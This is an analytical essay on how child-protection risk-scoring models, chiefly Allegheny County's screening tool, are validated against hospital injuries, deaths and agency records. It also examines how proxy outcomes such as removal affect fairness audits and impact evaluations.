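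That trial (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*) concerned a fictional farming cooperative, and the outcome was crop yield either per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Since both options were reasonable, the trial does not show that specialists would accept code that ignored past screening decisions. It is more relevant to the choice between further reports and removal as the label, since a developer can defend either. Only 15% of the participants mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions, so a child protection agency reading a developer's reasons for choosing a label might not learn that an agent had suggested it.

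## Testing scores against deaths, injuries and hospital records

Hospitals treat injured children whether or not child protection staff have screened in a report about the family, so hospital records can test a risk score in a way that the agency's own files cannot. In external validation, researchers check whether children who score high on a model trained on agency decisions also suffer more of the harm that another institution recorded. Rosholm and colleagues similarly compared Danish removal scores with later crimes against the same children.

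The test is indirect, because most hospital visits do not reveal whether anyone mistreated the child. In any group of children, the rate of a given kind of visit is roughly

r = m × v + w

where m is the share of children who suffer maltreatment, v is the chance that maltreatment leads to a recorded visit of that kind, and w is the rate of such visits from other causes. If high-scoring children have a higher r, the hoped-for explanation is a higher m. But their families may also use the hospital more, which raises both v and w, or their children may have more accidents, which raises w. Researchers can compare several kinds of injury to narrow this down. They can also add a placebo, an illness that maltreatment does not cause.

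### Linking reports to hospital visits in Allegheny County

For the first version of the Allegheny tool, a third party matched the county's reports to the records of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh by name, date of birth and social security number. The reports, made between April 2010 and May 2016, concerned 64,371 children. About a quarter of them (16,371) appeared in the hospital's emergency or inpatient records between 2002 and 2015, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The researchers dropped 19% of the hospital records because they had no diagnosis code or admission time.

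Each child then received the highest placement score from any report. Among children who scored 20, 3.14% had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1, a ratio of 17. The ratio was 21 for self-inflicted injuries but only 1.4 for accidental falls (5.25% compared with 3.79%).

The contrast between assaults and falls is the most useful part of this check, because if high-scoring families just used this hospital more, or were easier to match to its records, visits for falls should have risen about as steeply as visits for assaults. However, the assault codes cover attacks by anyone, including other teenagers. The comparison also didn't account for the order of events, so an assault could have prompted the report that produced the high score.

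A second analysis separated reports made before the hospital visit from those made after it. In the two years before the visit, the highest scores averaged 15.0 for children seen for an assault and 12.0 for children seen for a fall. In the two years after, the averages were 15.1 and 12.0, excluding reports from the first 30 days, which the visit itself might have prompted. The gap was already there before the visit, so reports prompted by the assault cannot explain all of it.

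### The second version and the cancer placebo

In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues reused the linked data to check the second version, which predicts only removal. They compared the odds of a medical encounter after a high-risk report (one that the tool would by default send for investigation) with the odds after any other report. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no association.

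| Group | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide-related | Cancer (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black children | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Other children | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation between the score and cancer, so they concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". The word "only" is hard to justify, because the score was more strongly associated with injuries in general than with abusive ones.

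The placebo result is also weaker than the conclusion implies. For all children, the interval for cancer extends to 1.61, so the true ratio could be as high as the 1.46 estimated for abusive injury. Among non-Black children, the association with cancer was statistically significant and slightly larger than the association with abusive injury, but this is missing from the conclusion. In a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, the ratios for abusive injury and cancer do not differ significantly in any of the three rows. By the same calculation, the ratio for injuries of any kind differs significantly from the ratio for cancer among all children and among Black children, but not among non-Black children.

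Poor parenting is not thought to cause childhood cancer. High-scoring non-Black families may have been more likely than other non-Black families to use this hospital, or the result may be chance, because childhood cancer is rare. If hospital use explains the result, it would also inflate the injury ratios for non-Black children.

The intervals may also be too narrow because the records are not independent. The analysis covers 82,211 records, each for one child on one report, but only 46,507 different children. A child with five reports and one later injury could therefore count five times.

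### Weaker associations for Black children

The score's association with later injury was clearly weaker for Black children, with an odds ratio of 1.41 compared with 1.89 for other children. Doctors are more likely to report suspected abuse when a child is Black, which might distort the results for abusive injury but would affect a count of all injuries much less. High-scoring non-Black families may have used this hospital more, which could explain part of the gap.

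*Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), a news release from AUT, the Auckland university where some of the developers worked, discusses a similar result from a later study. It describes the tool as particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children and suggests on that basis that agencies may be "under protecting these children".

A low odds ratio could also mean that high-scoring Black children had relatively few injuries, in which case the tool overestimates the danger to some of them. Or Black children with lower scores may have had relatively many injuries, in which case it underestimates the danger. These errors require opposite corrections, so the county would need to tell them apart by comparing the injury rates of Black and other children with the same score.

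### The 2020 hospital study

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, the later study, by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020. It covered 47,305 children from the same linkage and compared those in the top 5% of scores with those in the bottom half.

| Encounter | Top 5% of scores, per 100 children | Bottom 50%, per 100 children |
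|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Abuse-related injury | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

One reprint of the abstract gives these rates per 1,000, but only rates per 100 fit the percentages in the county's 2017 report. The researchers found no association with cancer.

High-scoring children were about three times as likely as low-scoring ones to have any injury and about ten times as likely to have an abuse-related one. This difference is more persuasive than the 2019 table, because a score that reflects maltreatment should be most strongly associated with abuse. However, 98% of children in the top group had no hospital encounter for an abusive injury.

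The 2020 study's ratios are much larger partly because of the groups it compared. It left out the 45% of children between its high-risk and low-risk groups, while the 2019 analysis compared the high-risk group with everyone else, including children just below the cut-off. That difference alone would not explain why abusive injury had the weaker association in one analysis and the stronger in the other, but timing might. The 2020 study's hospital data began in 2002, eight years before its first reports, so some hospital encounters may have come before the report that produced the score. The 2019 table covers only encounters after the report.

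In its press release, AUT described the study as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy for harm. The study showed that removal scores contain some information about serious injury, but not how much of the score reflects danger and how much reflects a family's contact with services. AUT also suggested that more intervention for high-scoring children might reduce harm. That depends on whether intervention works, which would have to be tested, for example in a randomized trial that measures hospital injuries.

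### Why deaths make a poor label but a useful check

Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are the outcomes an agency most wants to prevent, and they are much harder to overlook than other harm. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services counted only 21 children who had been reported more than 50 days before such an event, too few to train a model. The count covered reports made between April 2010 and February 2015, and the 50-day minimum was meant to exclude events that belonged to the original report.

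With the usual 70/30 split, developers would have had about 15 cases to set the weights and six to test them. With six test cases, a model with a true AUC of 75% could easily produce a test result between about 52% and 98%. Staff had screened out ten of the 21 children, so separate models for each screening decision, as in the first Allegheny tool, would have had ten cases for the screened-out model and 11 for the screened-in model.

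Even a whole state has few deaths to test scores against. Putnam Hornstein (2010), in *Do “Accidents” Happen?*, linked birth, child protection and death records for 4.3 million children born in California between 1999 and 2006. Youth Today's *Maltreatment allegations substantiated or not a risk factor* (2011), a news account of this research, gives 381 deaths from intentional injuries before age five and 1,438 from unintentional ones. A third of the children who died from intentional injuries and 17% of those who died from unintentional ones had previously been reported to child protection.

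That leaves about 130 intentional deaths among reported children in the largest US state. A hotline model could not have scored the other two thirds, because nobody had called about them. Still, an earlier report was the strongest predictor of a fatal injury after the researchers adjusted for risk factors at birth. Reports therefore help predict danger, even though Allegheny found them less useful than removals.

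A later Californian study, *Risk of Fatal Injury in Young Children Following Abuse Allegations* (Putnam-Hornstein, Cleves and colleagues, 2013), found that children reported for physical abuse died from intentional injuries at five times the rate of children reported for neglect, but had a significantly lower risk of fatal accidents. Testing scores against all injury deaths combined would mix these two patterns.

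*Preventable Injury Deaths* (Putnam-Hornstein, 2012) examined racial differences in substantiation by comparing California's substantiation rates with the number of excess injury deaths in each racial group. Relative to those deaths, Black children had no more substantiated allegations than white children. Putnam-Hornstein concluded that the data gave no evidence of systematic racial bias in substantiation. This is consistent with the weaker hospital associations in Allegheny, since a label can match the average risk of each group and still rank the children within one group poorly.

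### Allegheny scores and fatal events

The developers checked the first version's scores against deaths and near-deaths by counting every reported child who had ever been involved in such an event, 127 in all. Some of these children were first reported only after the event. When the predicted chance of removal was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a fatal or near-fatal event was 0.05 percentage points higher, a 50% increase relative to the average chance of 0.1%.

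The top risk class contained 24% of reports and 60 of the 123 fatal or near-fatal cases in this part of the analysis (49%). The low class contained 20% of reports and seven of these cases. But the developers had chosen the threshold for the top class to capture as many of these cases as possible, so the 49% is partly a result of that choice. Earlier events could also have affected a family's later scores, for example by leading to a placement that the model then used as an input.

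A stricter test uses only events that came well after the report. The developers could score 18 reports that were followed by such an event, and half of them had a placement score of 15 or more. About 30% of all children score that high, so the result suggests that higher scores are associated with these events, but 18 cases are too few to rule out chance.

Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the check for four candidate versions of the second model, using events more than 50 days after a report. Each additional point on the chosen LASSO model's 20-point scale added 0.074 per 1,000 to the chance of a fatal or near-fatal event, with an interval of 0.040 to 0.108. The figure for ordinary logistic regression was 0.061, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The LASSO model was much better at predicting removals, the outcome the models were trained to predict,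 with an AUC of 76% compared with 64%. This came with no detectable improvement in predicting fatal or near-fatal events, although there were so few of them that a moderate improvement could easily have been missed.

### The New Zealand newborn scores

*Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, published in *Pediatrics* in 2018, used births from across New Zealand to test a model trained on substantiated findings by age two. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, wrote that it had been unclear before the study whether the predictors "merely" reflected surveillance or reporting bias, and whether they were also associated with injury or death.

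The researchers built the model on children born in 2010 and scored 60,006 children born in 2011. Lin reports in *Greater rates of mortality linked to infants at risk for maltreatment* that the model had 15 predictors, including premature birth, three or more children in the family and a mother's own history of maltreatment. The study excluded families in Family Start, a home-visiting programme that might have prevented some of the injuries. It also excluded children whose only substantiated finding was sexual abuse.

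The table compares children in the top tenth of scores with all the others.

| Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Death after the first month, any cause | 4.8 (3.2–7.2) |
| Death from inflicted injury | 9.9 (4.2–23.3) |
| Death from unintentional injury | 9.0 (3.9–20.7) |
| Sudden unexpected infant death | 8.5 (4.4–16.5) |
| Hospital admission for any injury | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) |
| Admission for maltreatment-related injury | 9.6 (5.8–15.8) |
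| Admission for a broken long bone | 2.6 (1.7–4.0) |
| Potentially avoidable admission | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) |

The last row covers illnesses that might not have needed hospital treatment with earlier care, so it partly measures poverty and poor access to doctors. If the score reflected only general disadvantage, the ratio for maltreatment-related injuries should have been closer to 1.6 than to 9.6. The study therefore provides stronger evidence than the Allegheny odds ratios do that a model trained on agency findings can also identify children at risk of serious harm.

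However, the ratios for the three specific causes of death are nearly the same. Babies with higher scores were more likely to die from accidents or sudden infant death, as well as from assault. Some of the accidents may have involved neglectful supervision and others unsafe housing, and death records often do not show which.

The American Academy of Pediatrics reported in a 2018 press release that half the children who died from inflicted or unintentional injuries had scores in the top tenth, as did half of those admitted to hospital with maltreatment-related injuries. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, widening the flagged group from the top tenth to the top fifth of scores lowered the relative risk of death only slightly, from 4.8 to 4.2, so the wider threshold would have flagged many more of the children who died.

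### Hello Baby

New Zealand never put its newborn model into use, but Allegheny County adopted one. The county's Hello Baby programme, which began as a pilot in September 2020, offers support to every family with a new baby and the most intensive services to families in the top 5% of risk. The county runs the model six weeks after the birth unless the family has opted out, and families choose whether to accept the services.

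In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) describe training this model to predict removal before a child's third birthday. They used 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015 and kept siblings together when they split the data, which avoided the error in the first Allegheny tool. They preferred removal to reports or substantiated findings because removal involves a court as well as the community and the agency.

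The model's AUC was 93%, partly because the population included many very safe families, as in the New Zealand all-births model. In the test data, 19.9% of children in the top group entered care by age three, and these children made up 54.1% of all the children removed. The article swaps the labels for these two figures, calling 19.9% the "recall" and 54.1% the "precision".

For external validation, the team looked at events other than removal in the first three years. Children in the top 5% had 5.54 times the risk of a fatal or near-fatal event (interval 3.41 to 9.00). The article's discussion describes these events as maltreatment-related, but the definition also covers deaths from violence and accidents. The training data excluded children who died, so the model did not learn directly from those deaths. However, a near-fatal event could lead to a removal, in which case the training label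 and the validation outcome would come from the same event.

The published rates imply about 93 such events in the whole sample, around 21 of them in the top group. The rate was about eight per 1,000 among high-scoring children and 1.4 per 1,000 among the others. More than 99% of the families offered priority services would not have had such an event, and more than three quarters of the events would have happened in families outside the priority group. Those numbers are tolerable for a voluntary offer of help, where a false positive uses up a place on a programme, but they would be a poor basis for compulsory action.

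The score was much more strongly associated with mothers' later problems. Mothers in the top group had 30.5 times the risk of a night in the county jail, 27.4 times the risk of death and 14.8 times the risk of homelessness. The developers considered earlier homelessness, criminal justice and child protection records as inputs, so some of these associations show only that past problems predict similar ones later.

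Vaithianathan and colleagues also compared the model with two simple rules. Each rule selected about 5% of births, one by choosing at random from families on Medicaid and the other by choosing mothers aged 19 or younger. The relative risk of a fatal or near-fatal event under these rules was between 2.8 and 3.3, well below the model's 5.54. The model therefore captures more than low income or a mother's youth. A random choice among poor families is easy to beat, so a harder test would compare the model with a short checklist that combined poverty with earlier child protection contact.

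### Poverty, hospital use and neglect

Poverty can create an association between scores and injuries even if a score contains no other information about maltreatment. Suppose 80% of high-scoring children and 30% of others are poor, and that 12% of poor children and 4% of the rest have an injury visit, whatever their scores. High-scoring children would have an injury rate of 10.4%, compared with 6.4% for the others. The odds ratio would be 1.70, close to the 1.73 in Allegheny.

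A cancer placebo can show whether high-scoring families use the hospital more or are easier to match to hospital records. It cannot show whether poverty explains their higher injury rates, because cancer does not depend on unsafe stairs, busy roads or a lack of childcare. A better placebo would be an injury that poverty makes more common but maltreatment does not, though it is hard to name one. Falls come closest in the Allegheny data, but some falls result from poor supervision.

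Gaps in the linked hospital data are another source of error. Most children in Allegheny County use UPMC Children's Hospital, and Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the data as nearly universal. Yet three quarters of the reported children did not appear in the linked records. Some presumably never needed the hospital, but others may have gone elsewhere or had records that failed to match. All of them count as children without an injury. If staff had more complete personal details for families they knew well, those families' records would match more often, and their children would appear to have more injuries of every kind.

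The agency's response can bias the comparison in the other direction. High-scoring children are more likely to enter care or receive services, which may prevent injuries. The associations could then understate the danger those children would face without intervention.

Counting only injuries that doctors attribute to abuse reduces the effect of ordinary accidents, but the measure then depends on human judgment again. A doctor who knows about a family's child protection history may be quicker to suspect abuse, which would link the diagnosis to the records used to calculate the score. BlackDoctor.pro's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* reports that Black patients had 1.10 times the odds of a record of suspected abuse after researchers adjusted for socioeconomic and hospital factors. MDedge lists coding errors among the limitations of research on such records.

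Maltreatment-related diagnoses are uncommon in hospital records. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) covers 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Only 3.2% had a code related to maltreatment. Testing a risk score against these codes therefore requires a very large population, and the test will miss any abuse that doctors did not recognize or record.

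Neglect is even harder to check this way, although it accounts for most recorded maltreatment in the United States. In the first Allegheny linkage, 433 children had a hospital visit for assault within two years after a report, while only 13 had one for an accident due to abandonment or neglect. Those 13 had a high average score of 17.2, but they can't represent the thousands of children reported for neglect. A child who misses meals or spends nights alone may never have an injury that brings them to hospital.

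Even infants whom doctors identify as maltreated often have no earlier injury on file. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* found none for 70% of the infants it studied. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) notes that several medical screening tools identify physical abuse very accurately, but few cover all forms of abuse and neglect. Its own model, built only on insurance claims, had low to moderate accuracy. Some children without a maltreatment diagnosis had medical histories much like those of diagnosed children. A hospital record without an abuse code is therefore weak evidence that a child is safe, as is a child protection file without a finding.

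## Fairness audits and impact studies that rely on the same outcomes

Few agencies can link their reports to hospital records, so researchers usually rely on an agency's own files to test whether a risk model is fair or has improved the agency's decisions. A removal or a further report then serves as the proxy for harm both in training the model and in judging whether its errors are acceptable.

### Errors when a later removal counts as the truth

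Ideally, a false negative would be a report that staff screened out although the child was in danger, and a false positive would be an investigation that the child did not need. Agencies record neither, so researchers use later outcomes instead. In their study of Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues count a screened-out report as a false negative if any child on it enters foster care within six months, and a screened-in report as a false positive if no child on it does. They also test a second definition, which counts an investigation as a false positive if it ends without a substantiated allegation.

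Under these definitions, closing a report counts as correct even if the child then suffers abuse that nobody reports. An investigation that leads to useful help and keeps the family together counts as a false positive, as Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition of a false negative also assumes that agencies remove only children who have been maltreated. They accept that some removals are mistaken, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed the rate of these mistakes, so a change in false negatives over time is still informative. That argument does not cover harmed children who never enter care, because their number could change without affecting the count of false negatives.

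Many fairness tests compare error rates between groups. In the invented example below, 200 of the 1,000 children in each group suffer harm. The agency later removes half of the harmed children in Group A, a quarter of those in Group B, and no unharmed children. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the children who are later removed and 20% of all the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
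| Harmed children | 200 | 200 |
| Later removed | 100 | 50 |
| Removed children the tool flags | 60 | 30 |
| Other children the tool flags | 180 | 190 |
| False-negative rate against removal | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate against removal | 20% | 20% |
| Harmed children the tool flags | 80 | 60 |
| False-negative rate against harm | 60% | 70% |
| False-positive rate against harm | 20% | 20% |

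An auditor who treated removal as the truth would find identical error rates and pass the tool, although it misses more of the harmed children in Group B. The share of harmed children it flags is

60% × d + 20% × (1 − d),

where d is the share of harmed children whom the agency removes. Equal error rates against removal therefore imply equal error rates against harm here only if the agency is equally likely to remove a harmed child in both groups.

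### The 2018 fairness audit

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the placement model from the first Allegheny tool on 14,417 held-back records of screened-in children. The research team, which included the tool's developers, used removal within two years as the outcome.

They first rebuilt the model, because the developers had chosen its variables using all the data, including the test records. The rebuilt model had an AUC of 74%, compared with the published 76%. This suggests that the original errors, including splitting siblings between training and test data, had inflated the figure only slightly.

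The team then checked calibration by race, which requires that

P(removal | score, group) = P(removal | score)

for every group. The model failed this test at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20, removal followed for 50% of Black children and 30% of white children. A white child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with a score of 18. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that at this level the model appeared to overestimate the risk for white children compared with Black children.

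That conclusion is right if the risk in question is removal, but if it is harm, the same figures could have another explanation. Suppose two thirds of the top-scoring children in each group were in real danger, and the agency and the courts removed 75% of the endangered Black children but only 45% of the endangered white children. The removal rates would be 50% and 30%, even though the score meant the same level of danger for both groups. The team said it might recalibrate the scores within each racial group. If harsher decisions had caused the gap, recalibration would build them into the scores.

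The audit also compared error rates at a proposed cut-off that would flag the top quarter of scores. The false-positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some imbalance is unavoidable when a calibrated model scores groups with different outcome rates. The reason is an identity:

FPR = TPR × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

FPR is the false-positive rate, TPR is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags, PPV is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and p is the outcome rate in the group. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different outcome rates, their FPRs must differ.

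When the outcome is a proxy, p is the rate of the recorded event. In the example, p is 10% in Group A and 5% in Group B, although the rate of harm is 20% in both. An agency could therefore spend a long time debating a trade-off between fairness measures that its own removal decisions created.

Chouldechova and colleagues call this problem "target variable bias". They warn that removal may track maltreatment more closely for some racial groups than for others, because of differences in reporting, screening and investigation. To separate this concern from ordinary prediction errors, they suggest imagining an oracle that predicts the outcome perfectly and asking which objections remain. An oracle for removals would have no false positives or false negatives in any group, but it would still predict every unjustified removal.

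### The evaluation that Allegheny County commissioned

The county paid for an independent evaluation of the first version by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), under a contract with Stanford University. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They looked at the share of children screened in and at two measures of accuracy:

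- A decision to screen out was accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.
- A decision to screen in was accurate if the investigator opened a case for services, or if the investigator did not but someone reported the child again within two months.

A further report therefore counts against the screener in the first measure and for the screener in the second. The evaluators reasoned that a new call after an investigation with no case might mean the investigator had missed something. That is plausible, but a relative who calls every week during a custody dispute would make screen-out decisions look worse and screen-in decisions look better, whatever the danger to the child. The county had stopped using further reports as a label five months before it published this summary.

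By these measures, the results were mixed. The tool did not increase the share of children whom staff screened in, but a larger share of those children met the second test of accuracy. Further reports about screened-out children did not fall, and they rose slightly among children aged four to six. At the same time, the county narrowed its rule on home visits before a screen-out, requiring them only for families with a child under four, so the rise may be unrelated to the score.

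Case openings are a somewhat better measure than further reports, because investigators did not see the score. But case openings still depend on how readily investigators open cases, and later work has not settled whether openings rose or fell. According to a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a 2023 follow-up by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a 20% fall in case openings. Openings fell by a similar proportion among reports that the county must investigate by law, which the tool could not affect. An earlier draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found a rise, and the county calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive.

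The 2019 evaluation also found a smaller racial gap in case openings. More white children had cases opened, and staff screened in slightly fewer Black children. That is an improvement if the additional white families needed services and the Black families who were screened out did not. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the full evaluation less favourably than the county does. They note that racial disparities in accuracy may have worsened, and that the findings cast doubt on whether the tool improved accuracy or equity.

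### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, all in the less serious category that staff may screen out. About half involved a Black child. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the tool's effect as

(change for Black children) − (change for white children)

after August 2016. For removals, they added a comparison with the reports that the county must investigate by law, to allow for other changes in the racial gap over the same period. That analysis starts in 2015, because the county had deleted older records of those reports.

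| Outcome | Black–white gap before, in points | Change, in points | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 10.9 | −3.3 | 31% |
| Screened in, adjusted for the score and details of the report | 6.4 | −3.1 | 48% |
| Screened in, scores 18–20 | 9.2 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 | 51% |
| Removed within three months, with the comparison group | 3.5 | −1.7 | 48% |

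The last estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The overall screening gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then rebounded, though the reduction among the highest-scoring reports seems to have lasted. Those reports go to investigation by default, so the default may matter more than the displayed score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which compared shorter periods before and after the tool's introduction, found no significant change in racial disparities.

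The screening results need no proxy for harm because they describe the decision itself. But attributing them to the tool requires assuming that nothing else changed at the same time in a way that affected Black and white families differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the tool's timing was unrelated to other changes in screening. Yet according to the county's own summary, the tool was introduced along with the new rule on home visits and a larger role for call screeners in recommending decisions. The comparison group cannot remove the effect of these changes, because staff have no screening decision to make on the reports in that group. The estimates therefore probably reflect the combined effect of the tool and these other changes.

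Rittenhouse and colleagues also conclude that the tool improved welfare for both Black and white children, and this claim does depend on removals. False negatives fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. False positives fell by 4% in both groups when defined by removal, and by 18% when defined by substantiation. False positives defined by removal rose among the highest-scoring reports because staff investigated more of those reports.

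These figures are shares of all reports, so a general fall in removals would reduce false negatives even if screeners chose no better than before. Removals may have fallen in this way. Among reports that the county must investigate, the share followed by a removal within six months dropped from 5.8% to 4.3% for white children and from 10.7% to 8.6% for Black children. These drops are proportionally larger than the drops in false negatives. The trend is uncertain because removals within three months did not fall in the same group. Even so, the decline in false negatives is only weak evidence that screeners missed fewer children in danger.

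Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data consulting company. The estimates are smaller in the published paper than in the 2023 draft that the county cites. The estimated reduction in the screening gap among the highest-risk reports is 83% in the draft and 65% in the published version, though the two may define the groups differently.

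### Workers compared with the algorithm alone

Cheng and colleagues used the same data as the 2019 evaluation, from the tool's first two years. They estimated that if the county had let the score alone decide, the screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. The gap was 9 points with workers making the decisions. The researchers also interviewed and observed workers, who described looking at the whole report and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

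Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool for use without human supervision. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They ran the comparison because critics fear that an agency might one day automate screening to save money. The comparison is useful for assessing that risk, but it does not show that introducing the tool widened the gap. Before the tool, the gap was about 11 points by Rittenhouse and colleagues' count of reports. Even if the tool alone would produce a 20-point gap, screening that combined it with human supervision could still have produced a smaller gap than before.

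The 20-point figure also comes from the first version, whose re-referral model tended to over-represent Black children, so the current model might produce a different gap.

The comparison of gaps uses no proxy for harm, but it cannot show which gap is right, because some difference in screening would be justified if Black children in the data were in more danger. Cheng and colleagues also compared accuracy and found that the algorithm predicted its own target outcomes better than the workers did. They add that workers had a different aim when they screened reports, so this test may count sound decisions as errors.

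*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids part of this difficulty by defining an error as a departure from the model's correct output, which the researchers could check. During the tool's early use, a technical fault set some inputs to zero, so workers saw some miscalculated scores. They were less likely to follow these scores, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. The result shows that workers noticed something the faulty scores did not reflect, but it does not show that the correct scores measured danger.

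### Children with the same potential for future maltreatment

To estimate the unwarranted part of a racial gap in placement, economists need to know which children would have been maltreated if left at home, but nobody observes that for children the agency placed in care.

Baron and others address this in a Michigan study, separate from the Northampton County trial, by comparing workers who place children in foster care at different rates. If cases reach workers more or less at random, different workers' cases should be similar on average. Suppose that, among reports about one racial group, workers who place 6% of children see later maltreatment in 17% of all their cases, those who place 4% see it in 18%, and those who place 2% see it in 19%. Extrapolating to a worker who places nobody gives 20%, the group's average risk of maltreatment if all the children stayed at home.

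Workers who place 4 of every 100 children must therefore have placed 2 of the 20 with the potential for future maltreatment and 2 of the 80 without it. The same calculation for the other racial group allows placement rates to be compared among children with the same potential. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the Michigan study found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls involving white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of this disparity, so most of it arose after screening, when a tool like Allegheny's gives staff no score.

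"Future maltreatment" in that study means a new investigation within six months, a measure that unequal detection can distort. If people report Black families more readily for the same harm, a Black child with the potential for another investigation will be in less danger, on average, than a white child with that potential. The method would then compare children in different levels of danger, and the 55% figure would probably understate the disparity. If people overlook more harm to Black children, the figure would probably overstate it.

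Rittenhouse and colleagues applied the approach to Allegheny but used foster care placement within six months as the proxy for maltreatment. Reports did not seem to reach Allegheny's screeners at random, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the racial gap. Before the tool was introduced, staff were between 8.8 and 10.5 percentage points more likely to screen in reports involving Black children than reports involving white children with the same potential for placement. Afterwards, the gap was between 6.2 and 7.2 points. The researchers report similar results with later investigations as the outcome. This suggests that the finding does not depend on which of the two agency records is used, but both records could share the same bias.

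### A randomized trial with hospital outcomes

The trial in *Better Together*, by Grimon and Mills, avoids this problem by measuring children's hospital outcomes. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in Colorado (in Larimer County, according to Allegheny's research review). The researchers randomly assigned families to two groups, and the teams deciding which reports to investigate could see a removal risk score for only one of them. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The newest version of the paper, dated February 2026, covers 4,681 children.

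Grimon and Mills's main outcome was a harm index, the average of six standardized counts: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, maltreatment diagnoses, and intentional injuries. They used statewide hospital records and excluded the first 30 days after each report, when an investigation might itself lead to a child seeing a doctor.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of access to the score | p-value |
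|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Maltreatment diagnoses | −16% | 0.585 |

All six components moved in the hoped-for direction, but none was significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for injury admissions runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, shows that the researchers clarified the hospital outcomes in September 2022, when the trial had ended but they had only just obtained the codebooks. They had not specified the combined index in advance. The result is encouraging but needs replication.

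An evaluator who had only the agency's own records, and no hospital data, might have concluded that the tool did nothing. Grimon and Mills found no significant effect on further reports or removals. Further reports fell by an estimated 5%, and the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. Further reports from the police, which investigators often substantiate, fell by 12.5%, and those from education staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant. Grimon and Mills suggest that further reports may be an "imperfect and noisy proxy" for children's welfare.

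However, the trial does not show that removal is a good label. Teams that could see the score did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Screened-out children came to less harm later when the team could see the score, and investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of screened-in children, compared with 6% in the control group. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about custody, siblings and what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have had a similar effect.

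They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did no better than workers who had the score, unless an investigation had a very large effect on harm. It would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. These results agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding that workers reduced the disparities the score would have produced.

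The evidence on race is much weaker than the evidence on harm. Only 170 of the children were Black. In the control group, among children with below-average scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but some of the groups compared contained as few as 23 children. Estimated gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but the changes were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that these changes were jointly highly significant, a result Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error. Allegheny's 2024 review still cites the 2022 version for a 56% reduction in the racial gap in injury hospitalizations.

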